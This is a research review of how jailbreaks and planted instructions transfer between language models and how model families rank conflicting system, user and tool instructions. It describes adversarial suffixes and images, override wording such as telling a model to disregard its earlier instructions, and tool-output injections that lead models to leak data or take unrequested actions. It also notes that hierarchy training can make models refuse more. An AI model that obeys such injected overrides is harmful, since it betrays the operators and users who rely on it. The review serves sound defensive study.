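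When Zheng and colleagues removed one component of the method, its success rate fell from 84% to 9% on Llama 3.1 but stayed above 90% on Qwen-2 and GLM-4. Removing a second component as well reduced the rate to 11% on Qwen-2 but left it at 98% on GLM-4. So the prompts seem to have worked on many models partly because they combined several tricks, and different models were vulnerable to different ones. A prompt can therefore transfer at a high rate between models with quite different weaknesses.

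### Images that work on one model

All the models in the studies above are now at least two years old, and newer work has most changed the understanding of attacks that use images. In a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, a vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, a connector converts these into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the reply. An attacker can use gradients to adjust the pixels of a picture, much as GCG adjusts the tokens of a suffix, until the model answers harmful questions sent with it.

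In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried to make these pictures transfer between more than 40 open models and mostly failed, even though the earlier results on image classifiers and chatbots suggested they would transfer. Every picture worked on the model it was built on, usually within 500 steps of optimization, but on no other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Pictures built on eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on the rest.

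Schaeffer and colleagues then tested nearly identical models, some of which started from the same weights and differed only in some extra training data. A picture built on one of these raised the harmfulness score of the others' replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the source model. Training the same model further on the same data also weakened the effect. After two more passes through the data, the score was about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack. Pictures did not transfer at all when the connector was trained first and the language model later, instead of both together. They got strong transfer only by building a picture on eight near-copies of the target, and even this failed for the model trained in two stages.

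Here a routine change in training was enough to stop an attack, which looks like strong support for the view. But Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that the cause is specific to images. They distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representation of the input, and use simple algebra to explain why only the first kind should transfer.

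Suppose a network computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is a list of H numbers that represents the input x inside the network, and w is a list of weights that turns those numbers into an output. A second network represents the same input as Q⁻¹φ(x) and uses the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The Q's cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and any altered input that fools one will fool the other. Now suppose the attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ, but the second's changes by w · (Qδ), which is generally different. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging change of its size for the first network, the harm to the second, as a fraction of the harm to the first, averages zero and has variance 1/H. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, the typical effect is therefore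 about 1/64 of the original, and it's as likely to help the second network as to hurt it.

Gupta and colleagues think a picture acts like δ, because each model's connector encodes pictures in its own way, whereas text is an input that all the models share. To check this, they built GCG suffixes on pairs of vision-language models, without pictures, and tried them on 14 others. The same suffix could succeed on every request with one model and on none with another. The suffixes tended to succeed more often on models whose language model came from the same family as the source's, while having the same vision encoder made little or no difference.

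If Gupta and colleagues are right, the failures with pictures are poor evidence about text prompts. But their text results do not show that all models share the same weaknesses, because transfer varied widely and tended to depend on the language model's family. They also note that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the algebra illustrates the idea but does not prove that it applies to any real pair of models.

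Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, have since produced a picture that does transfer. They built it on a single model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and attribute earlier failures to overfitting, meaning the pictures fitted their source model too closely. To prevent this, they kept shifting, rotating and resizing the picture during optimization and penalized fine-grained noise. They also rewarded replies with the right meaning, whereas earlier methods required exact words. The resulting picture contains shapes that resemble letters, which many vision-language models learn to read.

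On five other open models, the attack succeeded on between 52% and 71% of requests on average, depending on the set of requests. The text that accompanied the picture accounted for some of this success. On one standard set, the five models answered 6% of the bare requests. In a test with four of them, adding the text alone raised the rate to about a quarter, and adding the picture as well raised it to 58%. On small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the whole attack raised the rate from 20% to 32%, on a set of requests from which Cui and colleagues had removed the most harmful ones.

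Schaeffer and colleagues were careful not to claim that transferable pictures were impossible, and the search now seems to have been a large part of the problem. When Cui and colleagues left out the techniques applied to the picture itself, success on the source model rose from 82% to 90%, while average success on the other models fell from 72% to 52%. The models were the same in both cases, so a prompt or picture can fail to transfer because the search fitted it to quirks of the source model, even if the models also share a weakness that a different search would have found.

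### Suffixes as fingerprints

A suffix that works on only one model can identify that model. *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) uses this to help companies check whether someone else's app secretly runs on their model. The company uses GCG to optimize a suffix so that its own model, when asked for a random number, will always give a particular answer, such as 314. It then asks the app for a random number and adds the suffix. Any other model should pick a number as it usually does, and will rarely pick the same one.

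Gubri and colleagues built 100 suffixes for each of three models and each number length, and collected ten answers per suffix. They then tried the suffixes on other models from a group of ten that included GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. In the table, a hit means the model the suffix was built for gave the chosen number. A false positive means a different model gave it, and the false positive rate is never below chance.

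| Model | 3 digits (hits / false positives) | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 99.3% / 0.83% | 95.2% / 0.20% | 76.8% / 0.001% |
| Guanaco-7B | 100% / 0.81% | 100% / 0.01% | 96.0% / 0.001% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96.0% / 0.10% | 97.0% / 0.01% | 75.5% / 0.001% |

With four digits, the false positive rates for Guanaco and Vicuna were no higher than chance. The suffixes also distinguished models of different sizes in the same family. When a suffix worked on the 7B version of Llama 2, Vicuna or Guanaco, the 13B version never gave the chosen number.

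These are the clearest cases of prompts that work on one model alone, but Gubri and colleagues designed them to do so. They optimized each suffix on a single model for 1,500 steps, three times as many as Zou and colleagues used, knowing that long optimization reduces transfer. They also barred the search from using digits, number words and other hints that a different model might pick up. Without this restriction, four-digit suffixes built on Llama 2 had a false positive rate of 3.8%, compared with 0.13% in the same test with the full restriction. Suffixes optimized on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together produced the chosen number on both models more than 80% of the time.

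The task is also much more demanding than a jailbreak, because the model must give one particular four-digit number out of 10,000. Attacks that need one particular answer should transfer less, as with image classifiers. TRAP therefore shows that a search can find strings that work on only one model, but not that jailbreaks are usually this specific. Some suffixes also stopped working on the intended model when Gubri and colleagues changed its system prompt, so their effect could depend on the surrounding text as well as on the model.

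### What the view predicts

If each model has its own weak points, a new search on the target model should do much better than a prompt borrowed from another model, as GPTFuzzer did on Llama 3.1. The advantage should be greatest when both models have had thorough safety training, because borrowed prompts will also work on a weakly trained target. Old prompts should also stop working when a developer retrains a model or changes its message format, even if the developer has never seen those prompts.

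If this view is right, models will also differ in which attacks they resist best. One model might resist suffixes but not role play, while another does the opposite.

The strongest evidence against the view would be readable prompts that worked unchanged on thoroughly trained models from several developers. The most successful poems that Bisconti and colleagues tested come close. Someone who holds the view could accept that a few such prompts exist, but would expect them to be rare and hard to identify from tests on a single model.

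## How differently model families resolve conflicting instructions

A model that doesn't follow a system message may be unable to follow it even when nothing conflicts with it. To compare how models rank instructions, researchers therefore have to test each instruction both alone and in a conflict, and measure how far performance drops.

Zhang and colleagues did this in *IHEval* for 13 models from five families. The benchmark has 3,538 examples in nine tasks, which cover formatting rules, language exercises, guarding a password and using tools. Each task comes in three versions. The reference version puts everything in one user message and contains no conflict. The aligned version spreads compatible instructions over several channels, such as the system message, the user message and a tool's output. The conflict version adds a lower-ranked instruction that contradicts a higher-ranked one.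 In one task, for example, the system message asks for a list of the verbs in the user's text, while the user's message asks for a Spanish translation. The table gives average scores out of 100 for six of the models.

| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
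| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

The reference scores are within seven points of one another, but the conflict scores range from 14 to 70. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest reference score and the lowest conflict score. Its score fell 13 points when it had to read several channels whose instructions agreed, and another 65 when the instructions conflicted. When models failed a formatting conflict, they followed only the lower-ranked instruction 87% of the time.

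In multi-turn conversations, the six models averaged about 60 when only earlier messages contradicted the system's formatting rule, but 18 when the user's latest message did too. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers usually train models to follow the most recent instruction when a user changes a request. This helps in ordinary conversation but works against the hierarchy.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used simpler conflicts. It attached each of six pairs of constraints, such as English against French, or at least 300 words against fewer than 50, to 100 writing tasks. Each pair was tested twice, with a different constraint in the system message each time. When given only one constraint, the six models obeyed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the constraints conflicted, the share of replies that obeyed only the system's constraint ranged from 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B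 to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. Some of the prompts behind these averages told the model it must always follow the system's constraint. With short prompts, adding that instruction raised the share from 47% to 64% for GPT-4o and from 14% to 32% for Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 10% to 12% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Preferences that have nothing to do with rank

A model can have a low rate of obedience to the system prompt without favoring the user. Suppose a model always writes in lowercase, whatever the system prompt or user asks for. If the system prompt asks for lowercase in half the trials and capitals in the other half, the model will appear to obey it 50% of the time, even though the priority of the instructions has no effect on its output.

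To detect such preferences, Geng and colleagues put both constraints in the user message, where neither outranks the other. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which a model satisfies each constraint, its constraint bias is

CB = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂)

A value of 0 means the model has no preference, and 1 or −1 means it always follows the same constraint. The calculation excludes replies that satisfy neither constraint.

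The biases were often larger than 0.5 in either direction. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, at least ten sentences to fewer than five, and leaving out certain keywords to including them. They differed on other constraints. For example, Qwen2.5-7B strongly preferred replies under 50 words, while Llama-3.1-8B preferred replies over 300 words. Geng and colleagues suggest that the shared preferences come from the training text, most of which is in lowercase, and that the differing preferences come from each developer's choices.

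These results partly support both views of adversarial prompts. An instruction that asks for what most models prefer anyway could succeed on many of them without exploiting any weakness in how they rank instructions. An instruction to write a very short reply might succeed easily on Qwen2.5-7B and fail on Llama-3.1-8B, also for reasons unrelated to how the models rank instructions.

Models also differed in how often they mentioned the conflict. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 20% of replies and Qwen2.5-7B in 0.1%. Even when Llama-3.1-8B mentioned a conflict, it wrongly followed the user's constraint about half the time. GPT-4o almost never made this mistake after mentioning a conflict, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training on the hierarchy. However, it satisfied neither constraint in about half of these replies.

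### The System Authority Delta

Balp-Straffon and colleagues built their 41 conflicts so that they could separate such preferences from the effect of the system message. The conflicts cover language, formatting, choice of words, tone and required content, and a program decides which constraint a reply follows. Each conflict goes through four conditions:

- **A:** The system message contains a constraint, and the user message contains only a task.
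- **B:** The user message contains the constraint and the task, and there is no system message.
- **C:** The system message contains one constraint and the user message contains its opposite.
- **D:** The user message contains both constraints.

Every conflict runs in both directions, as in *Control Illusion*. Conditions A and B test ability, which was high in all eight models. Condition C gives the system compliance rate, the share of conflicts in which a model follows the system's constraint. It was lowest for Llama-3.1-8B. Condition D shows what a model does with the same two constraints when neither has a higher rank. The System Authority Delta (SAD) is the difference between the two rates:

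SAD = system compliance in C − rate at which the same constraint wins in D

For this calculation, Balp-Straffon and colleagues use only the plainest wording of the two messages.

Suppose a model follows the system message's constraint in 60 of 100 conflicts, but follows that same constraint in only 40 of 100 when both constraints are in the user message. Its SAD is 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20, because the model followed the constraint in 20 more conflicts when it was in the system message. If the model had followed the constraint in 60 of 100 conflicts in both cases, its SAD would be zero. It would still comply with the system message 60% of the time, but putting the constraint there would have made no difference to the compliance rate.

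| Model | SAD | Group | Replies that comment on the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 | Hierarchy | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | Hierarchy | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 | Hierarchy | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 | No effect | 34.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 | No effect | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | Anti-hierarchy | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | Anti-hierarchy | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | Anti-hierarchy | 5.9% |

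The negative values are the most surprising because they mean that moving an instruction from the user message to the system message makes these three models less likely to follow it. A developer who makes that change presumably wants to strengthen the instruction. The groups describe only behaviour, since even Llama-3.1-8B has an internal signal from which it can be read which instruction the model will follow.

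A model's family only partly predicts its group. The two Llama models are close together despite a large difference in size, while the Gemma 4 models fall into two groups. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) notes that OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to prioritize system messages over user messages, so the result for gpt-oss-20b is expected. Gemma 3 27B, whose template has no system role, commented on the conflict in a third of its replies, making it the clearest case of a model that detects conflicts without ranking the instructions.

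### How wording changes the result

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also wrote five versions of the system message and five of the user message, and tried all 25 combinations on 50 tasks. With the other conditions, this came to 114,800 prompts per model.

When the user message told the model to disregard everything it had been told before, the two Llamas followed the system message at most 2% of the time. Gemma 4 31B kept a high rate with every combination of wordings, and gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 E4B showed no comparable drop. A system message that claimed absolute priority over the user raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 percentage points over the plain version, but it hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B.

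The collapse is weaker evidence for Llama-3.1-8B, because that model followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts overall and could not fall much further. Its failure to respond to the stronger system message is more informative, because it had plenty of room to improve. The two kinds of wording seem to affect different models, with stronger system messages working on models that already tend to follow the system message.

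This matters to anyone who develops a prompt on one model for use on another. Llama-3.1-8B follows the user's instruction under almost any wording, so trials on it would hardly distinguish a strong override from a weak one. An attacker could develop a prompt that works on it nearly every time, then find that the prompt has little effect on Gemma 4 31B.

### Conflicts with users and conflicts with tools

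That study covers eight models, all open, and only conflicts between a system message and a user. McCauley and colleagues tested a wider range in *IH-BENCHMARK*, with 32 configurations, each pairing a model with a setting for how much it reasons before it answers. Of the 2,323 conflict scenarios, 499 set a user against the system message. In the other 1,824, the user asks for something harmless, such as a summary of recent emails, and a tool's output contains an instruction that the user never gave. Some of these scenarios run in simulators, where the model acts as a coding, retail or health-support agent and its actions affect later parts of the task.

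A model passes a scenario if it keeps to the higher-ranked requirement. It usually doesn't have to complete the task as well, so a refusal can count as a pass. But a check of 10,000 passes in the tool scenarios found that models had fully or substantially completed about 96% of the tasks. The models also passed 97% to 98% of the benchmark's 365 conflict-free scenarios on average, so lack of ability explains few of the failures, as in the earlier studies.

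Average compliance was 84.6% against users and 69.6% against tool outputs. Models that did well on one usually did well on the other (correlation 0.83), but there were large exceptions. The table shows four models, one of them with reasoning both on and off. The last three columns break down the result for tool outputs into attempts to change the language or format of the reply, to extract information, and to trigger actions the user had not requested.

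| Model | Against users | Against tool outputs | Format | Disclosure | Unrequested actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% | 38.0% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning on | 92.7% | 61.2% | 52.8% | 46.7% | 46.2% |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning off | 71.7% | 53.2% | 3.6% | 87.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 9.3% |

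Claude Opus 4.6 passed every tool scenario in all five runs. It was less reliable with users, especially when they asked it to use tools that the system message had banned. In those cases it followed the system message 82% of the time. Qwen 3 235B failed nearly all the tool scenarios, though it passed 98% of the versions with no planted instruction. Because Claude resisted almost everything and Qwen almost nothing, comparing them reveals little about whether they have different kinds of weaknesses.

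GLM 5 and Grok 4.20 with reasoning are a better test. Their overall scores are almost the same, at 79.1% and 76.9%, and both understood the tasks well enough to pass at least 96% of the scenarios that had no conflict. Yet GLM 5 resisted about nine in ten attempts to extract information or trigger an action, while Grok 4.20 resisted fewer than half. Grok 4.20 did better on formatting. The two models are about equally easy to mislead, but by different instructions, as one would expect if models have their own weak points. These results are still averages, though, and not a comparison of individual scenarios.

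Turning off Grok's reasoning nearly eliminates its ability to protect the reply's format, but raises its resistance to disclosure and unrequested actions almost to GLM 5's level. In this respect, the two versions of Grok differ more from each other than the non-reasoning version differs from GLM 5. Model family alone would therefore be a poor guide to which planted instruction will work.

Models also reacted differently to how the planted instruction was presented. In the plainest version, it followed the tool's real output. The most elaborate version imitated a break in that output, acknowledged what the output contained and asked the model to set its task aside. Average compliance with the user fell from 75% under the plain version to 64% under the elaborate one. For Amazon's Nova 2 Lite it fell from 46% to 12%, but for Grok 4.20 with reasoning it rose from 51% to 77%. Someone who chose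 a presentation by testing on Nova 2 Lite would therefore pick the one that works worst on Grok.

### Why stricter rules help some models more than others

Developers can respond to such failures by making the system message stricter, which McCauley and colleagues call constraint hardening. They wrote three levels of strictness for conflicts with users and three for conflicts with tools. For users, level 1 states the rule, level 2 adds clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override it, and level 3 also gives the exact refusal the model should use. For tools, level 1 has no warning about tool outputs, level 2 has a brief one, and level 3 has a detailed one.

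| Model | Users, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Tools, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning on | 96.4% | 96.1% | 98.1% | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| GLM 5 | 80.1% | 99.1% | 82.4% | 61.4% | 70.9% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% | 28.6% | 32.4% | 40.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 60.9% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 31.6% | 31.1% | 35.2% |
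| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% | 63.4% | 69.3% | 76.2% |

In conflicts with users, nearly every model in the table scored higher at level 2 than at level 1, and Qwen 3 235B more than doubled its score. Level 3 has a stricter standard for a pass, because a model must both keep to the original rule and give the prescribed refusal. GLM 5 and DeepSeek V3.1 seem to lose much of their gain at this level, but a model that kept the rule and declined in its own words would also fail. DeepSeek V3.1's drop from 89% to 41% may therefore reflect trouble giving the prescribed refusal, and it does not show that the model broke the original rule more often. The overall scores for conflicts with users include the level 3 results, so they also partly measure whether a model gives the prescribed refusal.

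The tool scenarios don't have this problem, because the standard for a pass stayed the same at all three levels. Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite both started at about 31%, but the detailed warning raised Grok to 89% and Nova only to 35%. GLM 5 did twice as well as Grok without the warning but worse than Grok with it, so a safety comparison of two models under one system message may not hold under another.

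A warning is an instruction in the system message, so it can help only if the model already gives that message some weight. The model must also recognize that the warning applies to the planted text. Qwen 3 235B seems to have trouble with this step, because stricter wording helped it greatly against conflicting instructions from users but not at all against those in tool outputs. McCauley and colleagues do not test this explanation, and the two sets of warnings differ in content as well as in the source of the conflict.

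Zhang and colleagues had less success with a general statement of the hierarchy. When they added one to the system message, Llama-3.1-70B's average conflict score rose only from 14 to 17, and GPT-4o did worse in the tool tasks. Phrasing the particular instruction more strictly helped, but it helped users as much as developers. In text-generation tasks, the average score was 51 when a strict system instruction conflicted with a mild user instruction, and 10 when the system instruction was mild and the user's was strict. Zhang and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a defect, since a model that understood the hierarchy would follow the higher-ranked instruction regardless of tone. Developers can still use strict phrasing to improve a model's behaviour, but attackers can use it too.

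### Whether formatting conflicts say anything about safety

Most of these tests concern things like lists, word counts and languages, so they may reveal little about attacks. A company might reasonably let its model be flexible about whose formatting instructions it follows but train it to be strict about passwords. In that case, a poor formatting score wouldn't show how well the model protects a password. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to conflicts that matter for safety.

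The password tasks in *IHEval* partly test whether models rank the same on other conflicts as they do on formatting. The system message tells the model to act as a guard who grants access only for the right password, and the user tries either to get access without it or to extract the secret. GPT-4o was the best of the six models at resisting both and was also among the best at formatting, but the order of the other models changed a good deal. Claude 3 Sonnet had the lowest formatting score in single-turn conflicts, at 11, but resisted 47% of the attempts to gain access. Mistral Large had the highest formatting score in multi-turn conversations, at 60, but resisted only 24%.

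McCauley and colleagues' figures for tool outputs suggest that models that reliably keep to the requested format also avoid disclosing data, but that models that often break the format don't necessarily disclose it. Seven configurations kept to the format more than 85% of the time, and all seven passed every disclosure scenario. Fourteen kept to the format less than 40% of the time, and their disclosure scores ranged from 2% to almost 100%. GPT-4o, for example, scored 31% on format and 99.6% on disclosure. A model that ignores every instruction in a tool's output will keep to the format and won't disclose data. A model that follows harmless instructions in the output may or may not have a separate defence against harmful ones.

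The objection is partly right. Good results on formatting are a favourable sign, but bad ones don't show that a model will leak data. Formatting results are even weaker evidence about jailbreaks. *IHEval* leaves jailbreaks out, and McCauley and colleagues chose mostly harmless behaviours to minimise the effect of safety training on their results. Jailbreaks usually target rules that come from safety training, so a model could follow system messages almost perfectly and still comply with a cleverly disguised harmful request.

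Some evidence suggests that models also differ when the conflict is about values. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports how six models answered 100 such items. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied fully with all 100, and Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 each complied fully with at least 93. Llama 3.3 70B complied fully with 57 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 35, mostly because they asked a clarifying question instead. *IHEval* would count many such questions as failures, on the grounds that asking for clarification treats the two instructions as equals. This makes sense when one instruction outranks the other, but when neither does, it would penalize Claude for what may be the best response.

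Models often settle conflicts between equally ranked instructions without telling the user. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested five small and medium-sized models on eight pairs of opposing roles. When asked directly, the models often recognized that two roles were incompatible, but they rarely said so while carrying out the task, and they frequently favoured one role. How openly a model deals with a conflict also depends on the prompt. In *ConInstruct* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed awareness of the conflict in 32% of its replies when an instruction contained one or two conflicts, and in 64% when it contained five or six. Earlier, Geng and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned the conflict in fewer than 3% of replies when a single constraint in the system message contradicted the user's.

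### How long the differences last

Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, even for the same model. GPT-4o scored 70 out of 100 under conflict in *IHEval*, obeyed the system in 41% of replies in *Control Illusion*, and complied in 86% of conflicts with users in *IH-BENCHMARK*. Different versions of GPT-4o may explain some of the gap, but differences between the tasks probably explain more. *Control Illusion* requires the model to satisfy one exact constraint and reject its opposite, while many scenarios in *IH-BENCHMARK* only require it not to do something. The order of the models within a benchmark is therefore more informative than their scores.

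That order has not been stable for model families. Qwen-2-72B came second of the six models in the *IHEval* table, but Qwen 3 235B came last of 32 in *IH-BENCHMARK*. Claude 3 Sonnet came fourth in the *IHEval* table, whereas all six newer Claude models that McCauley and colleagues tested were in their top ten. Models from the same company can also differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 97.8% overall with medium reasoning, and GPT-5 Nano scored 58.9% with low reasoning. These gaps seem to depend more on the particular release and its settings than on lasting traits of a family.

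Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies. All the models in *IHEval* and *Control Illusion* belong to older generations, as does the whole anti-hierarchy group (the two Llamas and Qwen2.5-7B). Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and GLM 5 also have successors, which may not share their weaknesses. The broadest comparison, by McCauley and colleagues, omits two major families, Gemini and Llama.

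The best models score close to the maximum on the text conflicts in *IH-BENCHMARK*, but they still differ on other kinds of input. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) reports tests of how well models that also take images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, follow system messages. Models that followed system messages well in text did not reliably do so with images, even when the conflict had the same structure. GPT-5.4 did well on constraints about what the picture showed but fell behind Claude Opus 4.7 on those about background knowledge, while Qwen3-VL-32B was strong on format constraints and weak on those about what the picture showed. Tests of five styles of user override on the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B suggested that its resistance depended more on the form of the user's message than on the conflict it contained.

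## Whether the differences come from architecture, message format or training

If Gemma 4 31B follows a system message and Llama-3.3-70B doesn't, the cause could be the architecture, the chat template, the training or some mixture of these. Comparing the two models can't separate these causes, because the models differ in many ways at once. Experiments that change only one thing about a model are more informative.

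### Message format

Gemma 3 27B provides the clearest evidence that message format causes some of the differences. Its template has no system role, and its System Authority Delta was +0.02. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the template only "a plausible mechanism" for this result, but for this one model it comes close to explaining the result fully. If the template moves the system text into the user message, the conflict prompt is almost the same string as the control prompt, so there is little difference for the model to respond to.

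But a missing system role can't explain the other models' results. Gemma 4 E2B also showed no effect, although larger models in its family did, and the Llama models have a system role but were less likely to follow an instruction placed there.

A missing role is also easy to add, though it takes training as well as new role markers. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added a system role to the template of Gemma-2-9B, which lacks one, and fine-tuned the model on the same examples as Llama-3-8B. On each of four sets of attacks, Gemma then responded correctly at least as often as Llama, with rates from 37% to 100%. Wang and colleagues also tried to make the markers more distinctive by training the numbers that represent them inside the network, but this changed the scores by at most three percentage points for Llama and five for Gemma. The markers seem to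 matter only as far as training has taught the model to use them.

### Size and reasoning

In Gemma 4, the effect of the system message grows with model size, from −0.03 for the smallest model to +0.45 for the largest. But Google may also have trained the three models differently. Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest that the largest had stronger hierarchy training, since it usually sided with the system message without mentioning the conflict.

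Size does not have the same effect elsewhere. Llama-3.3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, yet their deltas were nearly the same. gpt-oss-20b had a positive delta despite being much smaller than Llama-3.3-70B. Size may help a model make use of hierarchy training, but it doesn't seem to produce the ranking by itself.

McCauley and colleagues ran some models with reasoning both off and on, which allows a cleaner comparison. The table shows compliance with the higher-ranked instruction. For GPT-5.4, "on" means medium reasoning.

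| Model | Overall, reasoning off | Overall, on | Tool conflicts, off | Tool conflicts, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.6% | 97.8% | 81.2% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.0% | 94.3% | 77.7% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 71.1% | 87.5% | 57.8% | 83.8% |

Both Gemma models kept the same weights when reasoning was turned on, so neither architecture nor training can explain the gains. Reasoning added 16 points overall for the 26B model, more than the 14-point gap between the two models with reasoning off. Someone who compared one model with reasoning to another without it could easily mistake the effect of this setting for a difference between model families.

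### What hierarchy training teaches

According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which the right response was to follow compatible instructions and ignore lower-ranked ones that conflicted. Wallace's team could not share its data under OpenAI's rules, so Wu and colleagues built their own version for *Instructional Segment Embedding*. They had GPT-4o split 10,000 ordinary prompts into a system instruction, a user instruction and data, and added a separate set of attacks for the model to resist.

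A model can do well on such examples without learning anything about roles. In the training data, the hostile instruction always comes from a lower-ranked source, so a model could learn just to resist text that looks hostile. Wang and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned on data of the same design. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and the user then made one. An extra sentence, placed in either the user's message or the system message, told the model to disregard its limits. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% of the time when it was in the system message. The fine-tuned version refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, respectively.

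A refusal isn't clearly wrong when the system message contradicts itself, as it does in the second case. But the original model distinguished between the two positions, and the fine-tuned one barely did. The training had made it more cautious and less sensitive to roles. Wang and colleagues built the data themselves, so OpenAI's own model doesn't necessarily have the same fault, although greater caution could also explain its improved resistance to jailbreaks in the system message.

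### Shortcuts in place of roles

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples to see what models learn about roles when there are no attacks to memorize. In each example, the user's text could be read either as an instruction or as material for the task in the system message. For instance, one system message asked whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?" The right response was "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question. They then tested the model on attacks against a password guard.

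The model improved a great deal on some attacks, but for the wrong reason. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the replies stayed largely the same. The model had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, whichever message they appeared in. Adding swapped examples to the training data removed much of this problem. On one set of attempts to extract the system prompt, the share of correct responses rose from 4% to 33% with the first training set and to 96% with the enlarged one.

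The retrained model then turned out to treat whatever stood nearest the beginning of the text as the privileged instruction. When a few general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the password rule, the model began to obey the user instead, and in one test its success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm when they came after the rule. To check that the cause was distance and not the meaning of the added sentences, Wang and colleagues inserted blank tokens before the rule in one test and changed only the numbers that encode each token's position in another. In both cases, the model gradually stopped treating the rule as privileged.

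Wang and colleagues suspect that pretraining makes networks very good at marking the first tokens of a text but gives them little practice with role markers, which rarely occur in ordinary documents. They left a gap in the position numbers between the system message and the user's, so that every token carried some sign of its role. With the first training set, this raised the score on the extraction attacks from 33% to 62% for Llama and from 70% to 92% for Gemma. It helped less against attempts to talk the guard into granting access, which Llama resisted 37% of the time, up from 33%.

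The position shortcut appeared in both Llama and Gemma, and the remedy reduced it in both. Two model families trained on the same examples can therefore acquire the same weakness, despite different tokenizers and earlier training. This is some evidence that models share weaknesses. It also suggests how their weaknesses could diverge, because a developer whose examples rule out one shortcut may leave another open. But the researchers fine-tuned these small models themselves, and the experiment doesn't show that commercial models use the same shortcuts.

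### Reinforcement learning on conflicts

More recently, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to avoid rewarding such shortcuts. In *IH-Challenge*, they trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's replies and makes it more likely to produce the kind that score well. Each task consists of a simple high-ranked rule (such as never revealing a PIN), a short program that checks whether a reply follows the rule, and an empty slot for a lower-ranked message. During training, an attacker model fills the slot by testing a message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, checking whether the rule held, and revising the message within a fixed number of attempts. The attacks therefore get harder to resist as the model improves.

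A model could score well on many of these tasks by refusing whenever a password comes up. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that only look forbidden and counted refusals of them as failures. When they left these requests out, the model followed the hierarchy slightly more often, but its average score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 95% to 83%.

With the full training set, average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The gains extended to conflicts unlike those in the training data, though not to all of them.

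| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public prompt-injection test | 88% | 91% |

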